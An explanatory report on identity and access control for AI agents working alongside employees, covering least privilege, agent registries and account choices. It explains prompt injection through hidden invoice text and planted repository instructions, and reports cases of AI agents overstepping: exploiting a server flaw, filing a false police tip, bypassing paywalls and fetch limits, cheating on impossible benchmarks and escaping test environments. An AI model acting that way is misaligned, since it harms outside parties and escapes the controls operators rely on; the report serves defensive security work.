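# Identity and access control for autonomous AI agents alongside human staff

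## How access works for employees, and what changes when an agent has an account

Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that controls who can use an organisation's systems and what each user can do there. It was developed around employees, who join a company, sign in to shared systems, change jobs within the firm and eventually leave. It also covers programs, which have long had accounts too. More recently, companies have begun to give accounts to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose their own steps. An agent may work for days in the same systems as the staff, reading a mailbox, updating records and preparing payments. Security teams therefore have to decide which of their controls for employees will work for agents.

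### An employee's access, from hiring to leaving

Before a hypothetical accounts clerk starts work at a wholesale company, the personnel department checks her identity documents, her right to work and her references. Because the job involves money, it may also check for a criminal record. These checks tie a real person to an entry in the personnel system. The company uses that entry to create an account in its identity provider, the central system that holds every account and confirms the owner's identity to the mailbox, the order database and the payments system. The clerk is now a *principal*, the general term for any person, agent or program to which a system can grant or refuse access.

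To sign in, she presents a *credential*, which is whatever a principal uses to prove who it is. A password alone is weak because attackers can guess it, buy it or trick her into typing it on a fake page, so the company also asks for a second factor, such as a physical security key or a code on her phone. The company manages her laptop too. It encrypts the disk, installs updates and can erase the laptop remotely. As a further check, the identity provider can reject a correct password entered on any other machine.

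Under *role-based access control*, the company attaches permissions to the role of accounts clerk, and she receives them by holding that role. She can read orders and prepare payments, but she cannot open the salary files. The aim is *least privilege*, which means that a principal should hold only the permissions its work requires. Companies often fall short of this, for example when people move between departments and keep their old permissions, which specialists call entitlement creep. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes much of the guidance in this field. Its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* lists overly broad role permissions among the problems that remain.

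While she works, the company's systems record her sign-ins, the files she opens and the payments she prepares. A central monitoring system collects these records and raises an alert if, say, her account signs in from two distant countries within an hour. When she resigns, the personnel department closes her entry, the identity provider disables the account and ends any open sessions, and she hands back the laptop.

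### Authentication and authorisation

Everything the clerk does on these systems depends on two decisions. *Authentication* establishes who is asking, and *authorisation* establishes what they may do. When she opens the payments system, it sends her browser to the identity provider, which checks her password and security key. The provider then issues a signed statement of who she is and an *access token*, a usually short-lived digital pass that lets its holder use named resources. The payments system checks the signature, looks up her role and compares it with its own rules before showing her anything.

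Two common standards follow the same division. OAuth 2.0 governs how systems issue and deliver tokens for authorisation, and OpenID Connect adds authentication on top of it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, propose applying both to agents. They also describe a separate, earlier step, identification, which gives each principal a distinguishable identity. This step is not trivial for agents, because an access system first has to determine whether it is dealing with a person or a program.

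Authentication and authorisation go wrong in different ways. If a thief signs in with a payments clerk's password, authentication has failed, even though the payments system then applies her role correctly. If the clerk herself can both prepare and approve a payment to her own bank account, authentication has worked, but her role allows too much. A security key stops only the thief, while a narrower role limits the damage in both cases.

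Companies used to do most of this checking at the edge of the office network, and a machine inside the network could reach many systems unchallenged. *Zero trust* is a design in which no user or device gets trust automatically, as PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) sums it up. Each system checks the account, the state of the device and the permission before it allows a request, whether the clerk is at her desk or at home. An attacker who takes over her laptop can then reach only what she can reach from it, which is much less than the whole network. Booth and colleagues intend to draw on NIST's description of the design, *Zero Trust Architecture*. Zero trust is increasingly common, according to NIST, but many organisations still lack just-in-time access, where a permission exists only while someone needs it, and still leave accounts with more permanent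 permissions than they should have.

### Agents, employees and service accounts

An *agent* is software built on an AI model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools. Official definitions are similar. Booth and colleagues describe systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. NIST, NSA and CISA's later *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an agent as having at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. (US government documents from late 2026 often use "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones used "AI".) Larger agents contain several sub-agents and further software to coordinate them.

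An agent uses an account through the software that surrounds its model. The software sends the model an instruction and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and an input for it, such as a search of the order database for a certain order number. The software runs the search and passes the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. The order database receives the request from the software, not from the model, and applies the permissions that belong to the credential sent with it.

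Many agents exist only for a single task. A *persistent agent* keeps its account and its memory between tasks, so it is more like a member of staff. It is not settled whether an agent's identity should last between tasks. Booth and colleagues asked their readers whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or should change with the task.

Programs without any AI in them also need accounts. A *service account* belongs to software rather than to a person. For example, a program that copies the order database to a backup server every night would have one. Its code is fixed, so an engineer can read it, see that it touches two systems, and grant access to only those two. Nobody can do this for an agent with the same confidence. Booth and colleagues pose it as an open question how to establish least privilege when the actions an agent will need are not fully predictable at deployment.

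| | Employee | Persistent agent | Ordinary service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the next step | The person's judgement | An AI model's output | Fixed code |
| How access begins | Hiring and identity checks | Someone deploys the agent | An engineer sets up the program |
| Proof of identity | Password and second factor | Key, certificate or token | Key, certificate or token |
| What carries over between tasks | Human memory | Stored notes that can alter later actions | Only the data the code keeps |
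| How many at once | One | As many copies as the operator starts | Many copies, all running the same code |
| Who answers for mistakes | The employee and her manager | Unclear, unless the company names someone | The team that runs the program |
| What prompts removal | Resignation or dismissal | No natural event | Retirement of the program |

An agent can hold a service account, because the term describes the account and not the software that uses it. Jason Clinton is deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), he writes that everything the company deploys sits at one of two ends of a spectrum. At one end, the agent has a single-purpose service account with no person attached. At the other, it uses an employee's own credential, and the employee at the keyboard answers for the result.

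He advises companies to govern agents that have their own accounts as they govern people, with an identity, least privilege, monitoring and an insider-threat programme that can respond in minutes. He says an agent's identity has to come from the identity provider the company already uses, so that the company can also withdraw it there. NIST similarly wants agents to be "first-class entities", each with its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and each bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

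One reader commenting on the NIST post objected that identity management cannot simply be extended to agents, because permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. That is true, but it also applies to the clerk, who could misuse every permission she has. To prevent misuse, the company also relies on training, a contract and the threat of dismissal, and an agent with an account may still lack these safeguards.

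### From a prediction in 2025 to the NIST project

In 2024 Lattice, a performance-management company, said that AI bots should be part of the workforce and have places in the organisation chart, but it quickly backed down after complaints. Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* described the episode in April 2025, alongside an interview with Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer. He expected virtual employees to begin appearing on corporate networks within the next year, with memories, roles in the company, and their own accounts and passwords. Agents at the time mostly handled one programmed task, such as responding to phishing alerts.

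Clinton listed several unsolved problems: how to secure an agent's account, what network access to give it, and who is responsible for what the agent does. He imagined an agent that, while doing another task, hacks into the system where a company merges and tests new code. A person would be punished for that, but Clinton asked "who's responsible for an agent that was running for a couple of weeks" before breaking in.

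In July 2026 Clinton wrote that agents with their own accounts, running work that lasts several days, already operate inside Anthropic and other organisations. The prediction had essentially come true, but it is harder to tell whether it did so within the year, because the two statements are fifteen months apart and he does not date the first such agent or name the other organisations. More generally, he reports that an internal agent wrote more than half of all the code submitted for review at Anthropic as of July 2026.

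Official guidance has moved more slowly. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for others to follow. On 5 February 2026 it released a concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposing such a project for agents, and took comments until 2 April. The paper covers agents inside an enterprise and lists three possible use cases: everyday office work, security analysis and software development. It would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for a later phase.

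The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk by one of its authors. A blog post in August drew on the responses to warn that early users of agents were repeating old mistakes with credentials, such as handing over their own passwords. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

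As of early December 2026, the project is still at the comment stage. The centre has posted a summary of the comments on an online resource hub and now takes feedback on a rolling basis instead of during a fixed period, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has not yet published a draft project description, and the practice guide that Booth and colleagues named as the final product is further off. PYMNTS reported that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, acknowledged in August that the government has no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents.

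Companies that deploy agents in the meantime can work from existing standards and from industry documents such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). Some of the standards are under discussion. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Much of the discussion struck her as not particularly new. Standards groups have worked on authentication, authorisation and delegation (letting one party act on another's behalf) for decades, and in her view AI mainly exposes the unresolved parts faster and at a larger scale.

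### An invented example: the clerk and the invoice agent

Suppose the clerk's company receives 400 supplier invoices a day, or one every 72 seconds over eight hours. That is too many for her to check alone, so the company deploys an invoice agent to share the work. Both read the mailbox where the invoices arrive, and they match each invoice to a purchase order by comparing the supplier, the quantities and the price. If these agree, they prepare a payment by entering the amount and the supplier's bank account in the payments system.

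The agent has its own account and keeps notes from one day to the next, such as the fact that a certain haulage firm always puts the order number in the subject line of its emails. It can also work through the night, when the clerk has gone home and her laptop is off. In the order database the two look almost the same, since each is a known principal with a valid credential and permission to read orders.

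The mailbox is more troublesome because anyone can write to it. A fraudster might email the clerk that a supplier has changed banks, and people do fall for such messages. The agent is vulnerable to this and also to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them. An invoice might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to enter a different bank account. The clerk would not see it, but the agent's software may extract it with the rest of the document and pass it to the model, which may then pay the attacker.

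Authentication would not catch this, because the request really comes from the invoice agent. Authorisation would not catch it either if the agent's role allows it to prepare payments to any account number. The success rate of such attacks keeps falling as models get better at resisting the instructions, but Clinton notes that it has not reached zero. Booth and colleagues therefore asked their readers how to prevent injections and how to limit the damage when one succeeds.

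## Judging what an agent may do with its access

An employee's role usually permits more than her job requires. An accounts clerk can read every order in the database, although she needs only those that match the invoices in front of her. A separate rule for each order would be a lot of work to write and maintain, so the company trusts her to leave the rest alone. It also expects her to stop and ask when something blocks her, to fear dismissal, to take orders from her manager and not from the documents she handles, and to be about as capable next month as she is now. Access rules depend on these expectations but rarely include them. People do not always meet them, and agents do so less reliably.

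### Spare permissions and blocked tasks

Employees tend to ignore permissions they have no use for, because trying them takes time and a colleague may ask why. An agent can try a permission in seconds, and may do so whenever it looks useful for the task.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find a fault in one of his programs, starting with the software the program depends on. He then left his computer. When he came back a few minutes later, the machine was opening a browser window and going to the faulty dialog box. The agent was still doing the job he had given it, but he had not told it to use a browser and had been fairly sure that it could not control one.

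Unneeded permissions probably matter more for an agent than for an employee. Some employees use theirs, for example to look up a neighbour's medical record, but only when they want something from the record. An agent could open the same record simply because it would help with a task.

A clerk who cannot open a file would normally ask somebody, but agents often look for another way to get access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that every task they set can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task may go beyond the limits of the test to complete it. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured a similar tendency by building "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more, according to NIST. Cheating on a benchmark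 is very different from breaking into salary files, but the result suggests that a more capable agent will not necessarily be better at stopping when it is blocked.

Clinton writes that employees also bypass security when the approved route is slow, and that most unapproved use of AI tools in companies starts this way. Companies can reduce this by making the approved route quicker, which may also help with agents. If the invoice agent has an easy way to pass a doubtful invoice to the clerk, it can finish its task without forcing a match.

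### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its own models had overstepped during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
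- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

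One case looks more like poor judgement. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form to say that it might have information about a killing. The form was for people to send in tips, so a permission check would not have blocked the submission. An employee with the same assignment would almost certainly have seen that this was not a page to practise on. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

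The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. Anthropic may have found the tip somewhat earlier, but the delay was still long. Cases like this are hard to spot because they produce no failed sign-in or refused request.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. According to Fortune, it is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company also removed web access from all internal tests. Cutting off outside material is harder for a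 company whose agent has to read emails from suppliers.

These cases do not show how often an agent will overstep. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a figure from a harsher setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, and exercises of this kind favour persistence. The rate for an agent that processes invoices is probably much lower, but assuming it is zero would be unwise.

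The wording of an agent's instructions can also contribute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The same advice makes sense in an office. If the invoice agent's instructions state that it cannot change supplier records, and an administrator later gives it that permission by accident, the statement will be false and won't forbid the agent from changing them.

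### Punishment and orders

A clerk who diverts a payment risks her job and a criminal conviction, but an agent has no salary, career or liberty to lose. The company can switch it off, and the developer can retrain the model, but these measures correct an agent afterwards and do not deter it beforehand. Retraining has one advantage over discipline because it can change every copy of an agent at once.

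Fear of punishment does not always deter people either, especially those who are about to leave the company or are sure that nobody checks. With agents, the deterrent has to work through the people responsible for them. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) holds the person or organisation that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome. That gives a manager a reason to restrict the agent, provided the company has made clear which manager is responsible.

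Employees know where their orders come from. A clerk would not mistake a sentence in a supplier's invoice for an instruction from her manager. An agent may make that mistake because its model receives the operator's instructions and the invoice as text in the same input, which is why prompt injection works.

OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a small fault. A file in the code repository contains text telling the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. OpenAI considers instructions to the agent a weak defence on their own. It recommends that the repository block unsafe changes, and that the agent be allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it into the main code. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm does not reach the live system.

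People fall for false orders as well. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, almost all security breaches have traditionally involved social engineering, or tricking a person. Companies have therefore never been able to rely completely on this assumption, so they also use training and second signatures. The difference with agents is mainly scale, because a hidden instruction that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on the others, whereas a fraudster has to persuade each clerk separately.

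### An upgrade to Anthropic's incident-response agent

Replacing an agent's model can change its abilities in an afternoon, while its account and permissions stay the same. Human staff acquire new skills slowly, and their managers usually hear about it.

This happened at Anthropic with an agent that helps engineers deal with security incidents. An engineer who gets a call at two in the morning has to open a chat channel, bring in the right people and document everything. Clinton says software can do most of this. Anthropic gave the agent three tools. It had read-only access to the logs of the live systems, which contained no personal information. It could use Slack, a workplace chat service, to open the incident channel and run the process. It could draft a Google document for the review afterwards.

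Anthropic's security team asks four questions about any proposed agent. The table shows the team's answers for this agent alongside plausible answers for the invented invoice agent. Untrusted content means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter.

| Question | Incident-response agent, from Clinton | Invoice agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it take in? | None, only the company's own logs and Slack | Emails and invoices from anyone |
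| What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? | Reads widely; writes only new documents and Slack messages, under a service account | Reads orders and prepares payments for the accounts department |
| How much harm could it do if it went wrong? | Mildly sensitive log lines posted in a restricted channel | Payments to a fraudster's account |
| What can the company observe? | Every action, in the central monitoring system | Every payment, if the records separate the agent from the clerk |

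The team was comfortable with the risk. In November 2025 it changed the agent's model from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 but left its tools, permissions and prompts the same. Immediately afterwards, during an incident, the agent found the root cause in a stack trace (the list of steps a program was executing when it failed) before the human engineer had arrived. For the first time, and without being told to, it sent a Slack message asking a second agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix.

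The second agent wrote the fix and submitted it as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for approval. A person reviewed it before it went live. The team later found in the first agent's logged reasoning that, after noting that its assigned work was complete and no human was present, the agent had considered fixing the problem.

Clinton concludes that companies should limit what an agent can reach and do, rather than rely on what they believe the current model cannot do. He also concludes that controls work even on unpredictable agents, since the request appeared in a Slack channel where people could see it and the code still needed human review. He estimates that the worst possible result was an uploaded code change containing a line from the logs. Anthropic has since made such requests between agents a regular part of its incident response.

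The controls held, but the original assessment had missed that the agent's practical reach included whatever other agents would do at its request. The assessment was right that the agent could write only documents and Slack messages, but a Slack message could cause another agent to write code. The most important limit, the human review, applied to the second agent's work. At a company whose coding agent could release its own changes, the same message might have altered the live system.

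The case also counts against Clinton's advice that companies quickly approve any agent that takes in no untrusted content. He writes that such an agent has almost no agent-specific risk, but by his own account this one took in none and still did something its builders had not foreseen. Other companies may not be able to say that their logs are free of untrusted content, because many systems log text that outsiders have typed.

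Replacing an employee can bring a similar change. A skilled programmer who takes over the clerk's job inherits the same permissions but can do more with them. However, the company knows that it has hired someone new, while a model upgrade may look like routine maintenance. Repeating the four questions at each upgrade is a sensible precaution. The old records of the agent's normal behaviour may also be less useful after an upgrade.

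### Measuring the harm that remains

OpenAI offers three measures that make the question about harm more precise. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Its *blast radius* is the harm it could still do with all its enforced controls in place. A spending limit in the payments system is an enforced control, but an instruction in the agent's prompt is not, because the agent might not follow it. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is necessary.

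OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is large. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent cannot send one by itself. But it has already read the records and might still disclose them through another permitted route. The company using the agent therefore has to restrict what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

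The invoice agent's maximum completed effect depends on the limits in the payments system. Suppose the system releases any payment of up to $1,000 without a second person's approval. One false payment would then cost at most $1,000, but 400 in a day could cost $400,000. A total limit of $20,000 a day for the agent would cap the daily loss at that amount. A limit on each payment may be adequate for a clerk who enters payments by hand, but software that can enter hundreds also needs a daily limit.

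These measures still depend on people's estimates. Anthropic's team would have had to include the coding agent in the incident-response agent's reachable surface, and they had little reason to think of it before the upgrade. Because estimates can be wrong in this way, it helps to start small. Clinton recommends granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task, which he calls least agency. Anthropic usually gives a new agent to a small group first, watches the records and then expands access.

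### A subscription renewal handled three ways

Sometimes an agent stays within every limit and still does something the company did not authorise. OpenAI describes an invoice process that relies on a document-signing subscription, which is about to lapse.

An employee who notices that a service used for invoice processing is due for renewal recognises that renewing it is a new commitment for the company, and refers the decision to someone with the authority to make it. A conventional program stops because the renewal does not match its rules for approved invoices. An agent may infer that the renewal supports its task, because invoice processing needs the service, and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the price is below the payment limit, every permission check succeeds, although nobody with the authority to agree to the contract has done so.

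A capable model might well refer the matter to a person, as the employee does, but the company cannot count on that every time. The payments system cannot determine from the vendor and the amount whether the bill is routine. Employees sometimes make the same mistake. A clerk might renew the subscription on a company card to keep the work moving, which is one reason companies have purchasing rules.

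A lower payment limit would not solve the problem, since a subscription can cost less than an ordinary invoice. OpenAI's solution is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for a new commitment. At the invented wholesale company, the payments system could refuse any payment from the agent that does not match an existing purchase order. Routine invoices would go through, and the renewal would wait until someone in purchasing created an order for it.

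### How far an agent resembles an insider

Clinton writes that an agent that drifts from its operator's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". An insider is someone who already has legitimate access, such as a dishonest employee. The comparison is useful because both have valid credentials, so defences against outsiders do not help. Insider risk also covers an honest employee whom an outsider has tricked or whose account an outsider has taken over, which is close to what happens in a prompt injection. A false payment may look the same in the payments system's records whether a dishonest clerk, a tricked clerk or a tricked agent made it.

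The comparison starts to mislead when it comes to motive. Investigators of insider cases look for a grievance, debts or an offer from a competitor, but in the October cases Claude was mostly trying to finish what somebody had asked it to do. The research firm Forrester applies Clinton's claim to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and harmed the AI company Hugging Face. Those models were still trying to solve the benchmark that OpenAI had set them. Monitoring only for agents that abandon their task would miss such a case. Anthropic has also studied the opposite case, in which models pursue a motivation of their own against a user's instructions.

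Insider programmes also try to prevent attacks by telling staff that the company monitors them and by training managers to notice when someone is unhappy. Neither measure has an obvious equivalent for an agent, so a company that simply extends its existing programme to agents will get less protection than it does with people. Agents' speed makes this worse, because companies often take weeks to contain an insider, and an agent can complete hundreds of actions while an analyst is still reading the first alert.

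"Indistinguishable" is also too strong once investigators look beyond the access records. A company can keep an agent's instructions and logged reasoning, and it can rerun the same model in the same situation with one detail changed. Anthropic has used such reruns to study why its models entered real systems. The logged reasoning may be incomplete, but an employer has no comparable record for a human clerk. Anthropic's team learned from the logged reasoning why the incident-response agent had asked for a code fix, which they might not have learned from the Slack message alone.

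## Registering an agent and choosing whose account it uses

A company can assess only the agents it knows about. It has a list of its employees because the personnel department records each one before she gets an account, but agents can start work without being recorded. An employee can install an agent on her laptop, or switch one on in a web service the company already uses, and it may then read files using her permissions.

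The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit security body, reported in April that 82% of surveyed organisations had unknown AI agents in their systems. Token Security, which sells security products for agents, commissioned the survey and benefits from a high figure. Even if the true share is much lower, a company that has never looked should probably expect to find some unknown agents.

### Finding unregistered agents

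Security teams can look for agents on the company's devices, in its cloud accounts and in its network traffic. Microsoft (2026) does all three with Agent 365, an agent management product that went on general sale in May. On Windows computers, its tools look for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. They list the devices it runs on and can block the common ways of starting it. Microsoft planned to add other agents, including Claude Code. Another feature connects to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms and copies the agents it finds there into Agent 365's list. Network controls can detect the use of AI services that the company has not approved.

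A search of laptops for unregistered agents will miss any that run on a vendor's servers, and a tool that recognises OpenClaw may not recognise a program that an engineer wrote last week. Making registration quick therefore helps, because staff then have little reason to avoid it.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include staff from Google, IBM and Amazon, puts this work first in its framework for agents. The framework has three phases:

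- **Visibility.** The company finds and registers its agents, stops them from sharing accounts, and starts keeping logs that nobody can alter.
- **Contextual access.** Higher-risk agents get short-lived permissions that depend on the circumstances of each request.
- **Full control.** The company tracks authority across organisations, requires human approval for critical actions and automates the search for new or changed agents.

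The coalition wants companies to extend their existing identity systems to agents rather than build separate ones. This is sensible, because a second system would add another place where accounts could be forgotten. But the coalition leaves automated discovery to the last phase, which seems late, because a list compiled by hand is out of date as soon as someone installs another agent.

### What the record holds

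OpenAI advises companies to record each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach and the actions it can take. It includes pilot projects, which are easy to overlook because nobody thinks of them as permanent. The coalition's registry adds version numbers, contact details, a risk tier and whether the agent is active. A record for the invented invoice agent might look like this:

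| Field | Entry | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments | To judge whether an action belongs to the job |
| Accountable person | Head of accounts | To decide whether the agent should continue |
| Technical contact | An engineer in the IT department | To fix or stop it |
| Model and version | Model name and date of the last change | To prompt a new risk review after an upgrade |
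| Tools | Mailbox reader, order search, payment entry | To see what it can do |
| Data reached | Invoices, orders, suppliers' bank details | To estimate the harm from a leak |
| Risk tier | High capability, high risk | To choose the strength of the controls |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 | To make someone decide whether to renew it |

The expiry date triggers the removal of an agent's access, as a resignation does for an employee. Without an expiry date, an agent that nobody uses any more can keep its access for years.

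The coalition bases an agent's risk tier on how capable the agent is and how sensitive the things it accesses are. A bot that answers questions from a public help page scores low on both and needs little more than a narrow account and basic logs. An agent that only reads medical records has low capability but high risk, so it should get access for one task at a time. Financial agents usually score high on both and get the full set of controls, including human approval. The tier affects only how strict the controls are, so even the help-page bot has to be registered.

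An agent's record also has to include its past configurations. Microsoft's inventory stores successive snapshots of each agent's platform, model, version and tools. If a supplier complains in March about a payment made in January, the company can check which model the agent was using then. This can matter a good deal, because a model upgrade alone changed the behaviour of Anthropic's incident-response agent.

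One record is still not enough to identify what acted, because the invoice agent may run as several copies at once. OpenAI therefore identifies an agent by a combination of facts. A *bill of materials* lists the software that makes up the agent, with evidence of where it came from. A *runtime identity* shows which running program did the work. A task identifier ties the action to a particular job, and further identifiers often record the session and the client program the agent used to make its request.

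Unlike the clerk, the invoice agent can run as several copies at once, so its records need to distinguish them. If four copies are working and one pays the same invoice twice, the runtime identity shows which copy it was, and the task identifier shows which batch of invoices it was handling. The bill of materials may show that this copy was still running last month's software.

The coalition similarly gives the agent a lasting identity and each running copy its own identity, derived from the agent's code, configuration and policy. This is a reasonable answer to NIST's question of whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task, because the company needs a fixed identity for the record and a changing one for the log.

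### Three choices of account

Once a company has registered an agent, it has to decide whose account the agent will use. The agent can sign in as an employee, act for an employee under its own name, or have its own service account.

| Choice | What the log shows | Who is accountable | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in as the employee | Only the employee | The employee | Work she starts and watches |
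| Acts for her under its own name | The agent and the employee | Unclear once she stops watching | Work she requests and will check |
| Holds its own service account | The agent, but not always who asked | A person the company has named | Scheduled, unattended or shared work |

Having the agent sign in as the employee is the simplest option, because nobody has to create an account and the agent can access only what the employee can. Clinton accepts this for Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that employees direct from their own computers. The employee directing the agent is responsible for what it does.

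The weakness of letting an agent use an employee's account is that logs attribute the agent's actions to the employee. CoSAI (2026), in the post that launched the coalition's framework, describes an agent that uses an engineer's credentials to make unauthorised changes to live systems, and the logs implicate the engineer. Claude Cowork reduces this problem by sending the company's monitoring system a record of every tool the agent uses, along with the user's identity. The payments system's log would still show only the clerk, so an investigator would have to match the two records by time.

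OpenAI and the coalition are stricter than Clinton. OpenAI wants every agent in a company to have an identity separate from any worker's, and the coalition rules out reused human credentials in its launch post. Clinton's position works while an employee is actually watching the agent. But people stop watching tools that usually work, and a separate name in the log is useful once they have stopped.

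If the agent acts for the employee by delegation, under its own name, the access token identifies both of them, and the log can record both. The coalition distinguishes an agent's own rights from those it borrows. In its example, an invoice agent's own rights include reading purchase orders, for which it gets short-lived credentials. When someone in accounts signs in and starts a session, the agent also gets permission to propose payments for certain cost centres on that person's behalf.

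Clinton is less comfortable with delegation, which falls on his spectrum between the employee's own credential and the single-purpose service account. With delegation, an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person is not watching, and he finds that this makes accountability ambiguous.

For example, the clerk might ask the invoice agent on Friday afternoon to clear the backlog, and the agent might pay a forged invoice on Sunday. The log would correctly record that the agent acted for the clerk, but that doesn't determine whether she, her manager or the engineer who set up the agent should be responsible for a payment she never saw.

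The coalition and Clinton disagree less than they seem to. The coalition wants to be able to trace an action, and delegation works well for that. Clinton wants somebody to be responsible for the action, and the company has to decide who that is. It could decide in advance, for instance, that the clerk answers for payments she has reviewed and the head of accounts answers for all the others. Delegation would then be a good choice for much everyday work.

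Having its own service account suits an agent that doesn't act on behalf of a particular person. Clinton's examples include agents that sort support tickets or review code. The invoice agent's overnight work would also fit, because the clerk is asleep and has not asked for any particular payment.

The account should belong to that agent alone. If the invoice agent shares one with the nightly backup program and two other agents, no one can tell from the log which of them opened a file. The coalition tells companies to get rid of shared accounts in the first phase, yet its framework allows a "crew" of collaborating agents to share a service account, with a label for the group. That may be convenient, but it again makes it harder to tell which agent did what.

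Some systems accept only user accounts like those employees have. Microsoft lets a company pair an agent's identity with a user account so the agent can use these systems. The company then has to write access rules for both, because a rule that covers the agent's identity does not cover its user account.

### What companies reported in January 2026

Many companies appear to mix these arrangements. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. It asked how an agent's identity usually appears when the agent does something, and respondents gave more than one answer:

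| How the agent's identity appears | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell agent activity from human activity. That figure includes everyone who did not answer "very clearly", even those who can tell the two apart fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them.

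Seventy-four percent of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, 53% somewhat and 21% strongly. This is their opinion and not a count of unused permissions, although they are the people likely to know.

Aembit, which sells access management for agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance ran the survey online, and its analysts interpreted the answers. It describes the respondents only as coming from organisations of various sizes and locations, so they may not represent companies in general. Even a random sample of 228 people would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. 18% said their organisations used no agents at all, and some of them may be among the 68% who could not clearly tell agents from people. The press release's statement that 85% use agents in production is hard to reconcile with that 18%.

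The survey is good enough to show that shared accounts and borrowed human identities are common, but not to measure precisely how common. It is from January, which is already old for a technology that companies are adopting this quickly.

### Several people instructing one agent

Choosing an account is harder when an agent works for a group. Suppose the clerk, a purchasing manager and a warehouse supervisor share a chat channel with an agent. The clerk can see suppliers' bank details and the purchasing manager can see their contracts, but the supervisor can see neither.

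If the agent has the combined permissions of all three, the supervisor can ask it for bank details. If it has only the permissions they share, it can do little more than look up orders. It could use the permissions of whoever is asking, but nobody is asking when a task runs automatically every Monday morning, so it would have no permissions to use. Everyone in the channel would also see the answers.

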